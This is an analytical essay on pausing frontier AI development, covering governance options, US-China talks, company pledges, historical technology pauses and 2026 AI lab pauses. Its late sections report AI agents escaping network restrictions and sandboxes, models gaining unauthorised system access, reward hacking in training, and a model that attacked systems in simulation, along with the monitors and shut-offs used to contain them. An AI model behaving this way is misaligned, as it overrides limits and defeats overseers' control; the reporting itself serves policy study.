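| Who decides disputes? | Nobody; a joint commission could only discuss them | The coalition, led by the United States and China | Not specified |
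| How do parties carry it out? | By destroying missiles and launchers | By moving chips to monitored sites and stopping forbidden work | By changing their own plans |
| Who checks? | Inspectors from the other country | Governments and coalition inspectors | Independent third parties |
| When does it end? | Never, unless a country withdraws | When governments judge that the conditions for safe development exist | When safety progress has overtaken the race |

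A company framework could start within months. The evaluators could work inside a few companies, where they could see how staff used unreleased models, and they wouldn't need to find every chip in the world. The framework could cover practices that a computing threshold misses, such as letting a model improve its own training without human review. It would also be easy to revise if a rule turned out to be useless.

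But the framework would restrain only the companies that joined. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI would learn nothing about a secret government project, or about a company that had refused to sign. A member could also leave as soon as it fell behind. The framework is therefore better suited to slowing down for a few months, while the leading companies stay ahead of the rest, than to pausing for several years.

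### Powers that governments already have

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to withdraw a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand documents and access to a model. If its evaluation raises serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act covers only the European market, largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and doesn't apply to military use.

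In the United States, no federal law gives officials a general power to halt a training run because it is dangerous. The government's order to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 targeted access by foreign nationals, and Goldstein notes that the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns. The department also controls chip exports, and on 16 November it further restricted China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations could rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These powers can slow foreign developers but do little to slow American ones.

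The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete models. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. That remedy depends on how a company obtained its data or treated its customers, so it wouldn't apply to a dangerous model that a company had trained lawfully. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials stop a training run.

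The United States has also given up a tool for detecting large training runs. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes a September meeting under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary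 Scott Bessent as the dialogue's first round.

UDN reported that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

So far, the dialogue has dealt more with accidents than with pauses. Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report incidents. The two governments would then need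 to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, and would need technical staff to handle them.

Such a channel could eventually provide the trigger for a pause, since each government would learn of dangers discovered in the other country. It wouldn't limit any activity or let either side inspect the other's data centres.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military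 AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Promises that are hard to keep

A developer can promise to pause without waiting for a law or treaty. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

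This is a commitment problem, in which making a promise is attractive but keeping it later would mean a loss. Suppose a company would lose 10 in business by pausing alone and 3 in trust by breaking its promise to pause. The company will break the promise, and rivals who know these figures won't believe it. If they all pause together, each might lose only 2, so the company will keep its promise.

The new policy may therefore describe more honestly what Anthropic would do. But the original pledge would have applied even when competition made stopping unattractive, and nobody outside the company could prevent it from changing the policy. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its lead is significant.

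Conditional promises have a different weakness. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises forever without stopping. They need somebody to announce a date for both and check that they comply. A contract could also add a penalty for breaking the promise. In the example, a penalty of more than 7 on top of the lost trust would make pausing the better choice for a company, even if it paused alone. A company might be reluctant to sign such a contract, but others could learn something from its refusal about how much its promise was worth.

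### Six months of work and three months of warning

Suppose that on 1 December, a company will let an AI system start designing its successors without human review, and this will lead to an irreversible loss of control. Evidence of the danger becomes clear on 1 September. The leading companies and their governments all believe the evidence and agree that day to pause, provided they can check on one another.

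The checks take six months to set up because officials have to register the chips, install monitoring equipment, train inspectors and agree on how to protect secrets. They will be ready on 1 March, three months after the harmful step. Everyone wants to pause, but the option to pause together doesn't exist when they need it.

To have the checks ready on 1 December, officials would have had to start by 1 June, three months before the evidence was clear. If they waited for the evidence and the governments then took a month to agree that it was good enough, the checks would be four months late.

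Now suppose that officials have spent the previous year registering chips, testing the equipment and choosing who will judge the evidence, and that only two months of work remain. If they start on 1 September, the checks will be ready on 1 November. Even if the governments first take a month to decide, the checks will be ready on 1 December, with no time to spare.

Without that preparation, the company could still postpone the step voluntarily until March, but it would spend those three months not knowing whether its rivals had stopped too.

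## What past pauses and reversals show

Scientists and governments have stopped powerful technologies before, usually without years of preparation. The table compares two pauses in biological research with two phase-outs of technologies already in wide use.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus experiments, 2014–17 | Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1987 | German nuclear power, 2011–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
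| What stopped? | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | US federal funding for making certain viruses more dangerous | Nearly all production of the chemicals | All 17 reactors |
| Who could enforce it? | Nobody by law, but funders and colleagues had influence | The US government, for work it paid for | Member governments, with trade restrictions on outsiders | The German government |
| How long did it last? | Seven months | Three years and two months | Permanently | Permanently |
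| What did people learn meanwhile? | How to contain the experiments | How to review proposals, but little about the size of the risk | Which substitutes worked, and that some harmed the climate | What could replace nuclear power, and at what cost |
| How did it end? | Work resumed under strict rules, which later became looser | Officials began reviewing risky projects one by one | It continues | The last reactors closed in April 2023 |
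| What could nobody restore? | Lost research time | Lost research time | The health of people already harmed | Reactors already dismantled, and lives lost to extra air pollution |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

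In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but few laboratories could do this work, and most of them depended on public grants. A scientist who ignored the letter would also have had trouble publishing the results. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium.

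About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

After the moratorium ended, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines in June 1976 for everyone who received its money. The following year, a team in San Francisco destroyed its copies of the rat insulin gene and started again because it had made them with a tool the NIH hadn't yet approved.

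Later evidence was reassuring. The usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979, researchers reported that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

Most of this evidence came after the moratorium, from research done under containment. In the terms used earlier, this was mainly learning by use on a small scale. The seven months gave scientists time to agree on how to proceed, but they learned little about the danger by waiting.

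The agreement also did not cover biological weapons, which the organisers of the Asilomar meeting had left off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop weapons. The pause relied on grants and reputations, so it could not affect a secret military programme.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well again. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, he wrote that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

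### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, because it gives a virus a new ability. Supporters hoped it would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that an altered virus would escape. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

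The American government imposed a broader pause on 17 October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories. It stopped funding research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop, and it had no authority over research that other countries funded.

The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to the NIH, which later made exceptions for ten. Some of the affected scientists had been adapting MERS to infect mice so they could test vaccines and treatments. The pause's wording covered useful work like this, but it could also leave out work that critics considered dangerous. In 2016, NIH officials questioned whether the pause covered a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, and decided it didn't. People still dispute that decision.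 Any rule based on what an experiment is likely to produce depends on someone's prediction, and the scientist proposing the experiment often knows the most about it.

During the pause, consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, and an advisory board recommended extra review for the most worrying projects. But the assessment relied heavily on models and uncertain accident rates, so it didn't establish how dangerous the research was. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the government had a review procedure.

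The first pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research produced a process for making funding decisions, but it didn't satisfy critics for long. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend the funding again, at least until they had a new policy.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

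Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first, it required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved, they brought forward the deadlines and extended the treaty to more chemicals. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

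The CFC industry was unusually easy to deal with. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and they could expect to profit from the replacements. Some of those replacements, HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

Scientists also detected cheating by measuring the air, although it took them about six years. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

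Undoing the damage to the ozone layer takes much longer than ending CFC production. CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so half of any amount released will still be there some 70 years later. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme forecast that, if policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date is almost 80 years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Recovery will not reverse skin cancers that the extra ultraviolet light has already caused.

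### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany first decided to phase out nuclear power in a 2000 agreement between the government and the power companies, which became law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel then announced a three-month moratorium and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down while experts reviewed their safety.

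Those reactors never restarted. On 30 June 2011, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a gas shortage, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

Enforcing the exit was simple, because only four companies ran the reactors and nobody can hide a nuclear power station. But Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that some of the companies deserved compensation for the government's change of policy, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay all four a total of about €2.4 billion.

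The larger costs are in dispute. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate how the electricity system would have run without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that fossil fuels and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2020 working paper put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of some 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths. The economists concluded that the benefits of fewer accidents and less waste were too small to justify the exit.

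In 2024, Jan Emblemsvåg, a Norwegian engineer, estimated that Germany spent €696 billion on its energy transition between 2002 and 2022, and could have cut emissions further for half the money by keeping its reactors and building new ones. His comparison covers far more than Germany's nuclear exit, and he assumes that the country could have built reactors at a reasonable price. France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate.

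Renewable sources supplied about a sixth of Germany's electricity in 2010 and more than half in 2023, while coal use fell. Defenders of the nuclear exit cite these changes, but they don't refute Jarvis and his colleagues, because coal use might have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running. A better defence would be that the exit itself increased investment in renewables, but nobody can observe how much renewable capacity Germany would have built without it.

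Germany also made its exit from nuclear power hard to undo. Since 2017, the law has required operators to begin dismantling closed reactors promptly instead of sealing them and dismantling them later. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. A later government can repeal the ban, but it would have to rebuild much of what was closed.

### The AI pauses of 2026

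AI companies imposed much shorter pauses on themselves in 2026.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The attack on Hugging Face, then evidence that a new model might have critical hacking ability | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Stronger security and monitoring, and more evidence that models behaved as intended | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
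| OpenAI, September | An agent gained limited internet access during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that the fix worked, and further attempts to break the defences | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | A public release planned for October | None reported | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, summer | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training | New safeguards, and commitments from outside testers | Tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August |
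| Anthropic, November | No incident | Initial training of its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Delayed until at least January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first pause. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this two-week pause on 18 August, but it probably began in July, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on 30 July that Altman had spoken of a pause in training.

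On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It held back its largest planned training run while it tried smaller ones and tested its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, though some small experimental runs were still on hold four days later.

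The new safeguards required ongoing computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The safeguards soon failed when, on 20 September, an agent got past network restrictions during a training run. An automatic shut-off didn't work, and staff took two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run by hand, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and retested its defences. It said it would not resume training the model involved, Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga'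 de agentes* (2026) reported.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause, and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The company announced the wider pause on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about six days.

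OpenAI used the time to have AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from their isolated environments, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. This was a useful case of learning by waiting, because the tests could go ahead while the riskier work was paused. But OpenAI decided for itself that the fixes were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

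When OpenAI announced the pause, Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or just patch the problem and resume as soon as possible. The repairs OpenAI has described mostly make it harder for a model to escape containment, which is quicker than training a model not to try.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due for release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI can easily reverse this decision, which doesn't by itself prevent internal use of the model.

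### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pauses after that summer's incidents. The company stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking skills of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests too. It resumed testing after adding a monitor that blocks attempts to escape and asking outside testers to commit to precautions. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 31 August, some of that training was still waiting for manual review or a better monitor.

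Anthropic paused tests that had become dangerous, but it had relied on those tests to find out what its models could do. If a company stops testing its models but keeps training them, its knowledge of them may fall behind as they improve. Anthropic reduced this problem by also limiting training and by keeping the break in its own tests short.

Anthropic had also reversed or paused some of its work before these incidents. In February, it noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier saved copy that had not learned this behaviour. Few technologies allow such a clean reversal, and it was possible here because Anthropic noticed the problem early and the model was still on the company's own computers. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and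 found problems with more than 10 per cent of them.

During the summer, Anthropic also investigated what would have happened without such checks by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems to get a high score, while the company's released models did not misbehave as badly. This suggests that pausing to repair training tasks can prevent serious harm, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a real incident.

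The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different, because no incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve weight protection and alignment before training its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks.

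The delay covers pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, which Anthropic itself will judge.

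### What carries over to AI

Stopping is easier when few people have to agree. Four companies ran Germany's reactors, and a handful of producers dominated the market for CFCs. Frontier training is similar because only a few companies can afford it. Published weights are harder to withdraw because anyone can copy the files, while making CFCs required a factory. The older cases therefore give more reason to think that large training runs can be paused than that open models can be withdrawn.

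It also helps if outsiders can see whether the activity has stopped. They can see reactors and detect banned chemicals in air samples, but they could see the AI pauses only when the companies chose to disclose them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused part of its training for several weeks. OpenAI took more than three weeks to announce that its September pause was over. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have stayed paused for those weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

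Substitutes made the older restrictions bearable. Refrigerator makers could use other chemicals, Germany had other power stations, and biologists could work with weakened bacteria. AI companies can keep selling their existing models while they pause the next one, so a short pause in training affects customers little, but a long pause would deprive them of the improvements they had hoped for, which have no obvious substitute.

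AI compares least favorably with past cases on competition. The biologists of 1974 competed for prizes, but they had no investors, and they all stopped at once. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and capital, and both also face competition from Chinese companies. They have still stopped some work on their own, but the pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks, and the companies continued other research throughout.

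The AI pauses also dealt with problems that engineers could fix quickly. OpenAI, for example, could repair a network restriction and check that it worked. A company that paused because nobody knew how to make a more capable model trustworthy might have no specific repairs to make. It would be more like the virus researchers, whose pause lasted three years without settling the main question.

### Do temporary pauses become permanent?

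These cases give limited support to the worry that a pause will become a ban. The moratorium on recombinant DNA ended after seven months, and the rules that replaced it became looser. The flu researchers' pause, intended to last 60 days, lasted a year, and the American funding pause lasted more than three years, but both ended. OpenAI's two training pauses are over, apart from the work it chose to abandon. Anthropic has resumed most of what it stopped in the summer, and its latest delay is too recent to be evidence either way.

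Germany is the exception, since a three-month moratorium led to the permanent closure of eight reactors. Parliament explicitly decided on the closures about two weeks after the moratorium expired, largely returning to a plan that had been law since 2002. The case is better evidence that a pause can give a technology's opponents an opportunity than that people forget to end one.

A pause can last long after it was due to be reconsidered. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to reconsider by 1990. The suspension is still in force, although Norway and Iceland have hunted whales under objections to it and Japan left the commission in 2019. Pauses can also break down. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month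 set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

In each pause that ended, somebody with the power to lift it wanted the work to resume and had a procedure or a set of repairs that could justify resuming. Many members of the whaling commission came to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so better information about whale numbers wasn't enough to change their votes. A pause on AI would be more likely to end if the people deciding still wanted the technology once it was safe.

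We can't reliably estimate from these cases how often pauses become permanent, because famous cases are not a representative sample. People remember Asilomar partly because it ended well. A pause that lasts for decades may come to be called a ban, and one that collapses within a week may go unrecorded. Suppose that 20 out of 100 pauses become permanent, and that historians cover half of the pauses that ended but only a tenth of the permanent ones. Readers will then find 40 pauses that ended and 2 that became permanent, and will conclude that about 5 per cent become permanent instead of 20.

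The AI cases have a similar bias, because they include only the pauses that companies disclosed. A company has good reason to publicise a pause that makes it look responsible, and less reason to mention that managers refused a pause its staff proposed.
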